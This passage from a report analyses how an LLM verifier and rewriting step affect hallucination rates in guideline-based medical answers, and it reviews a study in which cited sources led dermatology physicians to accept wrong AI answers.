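Most of the 59 errors were close to the actual guideline text. Twenty-five involved a wrong number, such as a threshold or dose, and 14 misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only six involved content attributed to a part of a guideline that didn't contain it.

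After correction, 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%) contained a real error that the verifier still flagged. These answers contained 49 such errors, and the corrections had introduced 17 of them (35%).

### How these figures fit together

The verifier accepted 14,274 claims and flagged only 606, about 4% of the total, so half of the flags can be wrong even if few answers contain a flagged error. The 35% is also a share of a small number, the 49 errors that remained. Only 26 of those were unresolved errors from the original answers, while correction introduced 17.

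Incorrect flags can cause new errors. Suppose an answer correctly gives the over-the-counter limit for ibuprofen as 1,200 mg, but the search finds a passage about prescription doses. The verifier might refute the claim, and the model would then change the limit to 2,400 mg. In the study, the verifier flagged 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guidelines, and 15 of them became false after rewriting.

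The figures for one run and three runs are harder to interpret, because GPT-5.4 wrote a new answer in each run. If the verifier flagged an error only once, it may have missed the error in the other two answers, or those answers may not have contained it. The 36% to 41% for one run therefore doesn't measure how many of the errors in a given answer the verifier catches. The 71% to 80% for three runs doesn't show how many errors repeated checks would remove from a single answer either. To measure that, the researchers would have to check the same answer three times.

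The 1.7% also leaves out every error that the verifier accepted. To estimate how many there were, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five errors. One gave a threshold for a fast heart rhythm as 175 beats a minute instead of 170, and another upgraded a Class IIa recommendation to Class I. The sample deliberately included a larger share of doubtful claims. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%), which would be about 452 of the 14,274.

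Combining the two kinds of error gives a rough estimate of the system's overall effect. The estimate assumes that rewriting left the accepted errors unchanged, which is likely, because the model was supposed to change only refuted claims.

| Wrong claims | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the verifier | 284 | 49 |
| Accepted by the verifier (estimate) | 452 | 452 |
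| Total | 736 | 501 |

On these figures, the verifier caught 284 of 736 wrong claims (39%), and the whole process removed about a third of them. Given the confidence interval, the reduction could be from 19% to 62%. Masimov and colleagues describe a reduction of "roughly an order of magnitude", but their comparison is between 284 claims and 32 answers, and it omits the wrong claims that the verifier accepted.

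The share of answers with an error is probably well above 1.7% too. The verifier accepted about 7.4 claims per answer. If 3.2% of those claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about 21% of answers contain at least one wrong claim.

A second verifier could reduce the harm from incorrect flags. GPT-5.4 rechecked the 606 flagged claims and also classified 383 as contradicting the guidelines. Of these, 234 (61%) were true hallucinations, compared with 47% of all flagged claims. Rewriting only the claims that both verifiers refuted would therefore avoid many unnecessary changes, but it would leave 50 flagged hallucinations uncorrected.

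Disagreement between verifiers can also show which claims a person should check, as disagreement between repeated answers can. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of 300 accepted claims, and the internist judged three of those 11 wrong, compared with two of 89 undisputed claims. However, GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have made some of the same mistakes when checking them.

### What readers check and notice

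A reader can often check whether a source exists by opening the link, and whether it supports a simple claim by reading the relevant passage. A patient can check the ibuprofen limit on the packet in seconds. Judging whether a trial applies to someone with kidney disease takes more knowledge, and omissions are hard to notice because they have no citation to check.

Long answers are impractical to check. In *Med-V1 (2026)*, GPT-5's answers to medical questions contained about 19 to 36 claims on average, depending on the citation instructions, compared with 5 to 7 for GPT-4o. At one minute per claim, checking a GPT-5 answer could take more than half an hour.

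Most people probably don't check AI answers at all. Agnoli and colleagues cite research showing that people who see an AI Overview click on fewer search results and rarely compare the overview with its sources. But American and Dutch physicians interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* described checking answers by looking at the references, asking the model further questions or relying on their own knowledge and gut feeling. The interviews don't show how many errors the physicians caught.

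Citations can also lead doctors to accept a wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from a retrieval system running on Llama 4 Scout. They rated whether each cited source supported that answer and could then change their own.

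Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the system's help. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one source supported the system's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found no support.

The next table shows what happened when the physician and the system initially disagreed and one of them was right.

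| Situation | A citation seemed to support the system | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. They had looked at the sources, so telling them to check citations wouldn't have prevented these errors.

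The experiment doesn't prove that the citations caused the physicians to change their minds. Those who already found the system's answer convincing may have been more likely to judge its sources supportive. Researchers could test whether citations have this effect by randomly assigning physicians to see the same wrong answer with or without a relevant-looking citation. The experiment also required participants to rate every source, so it doesn't show how often doctors would open citations on their own. It didn't include patients, who would usually have less medical knowledge with which to resist a wrong answer.
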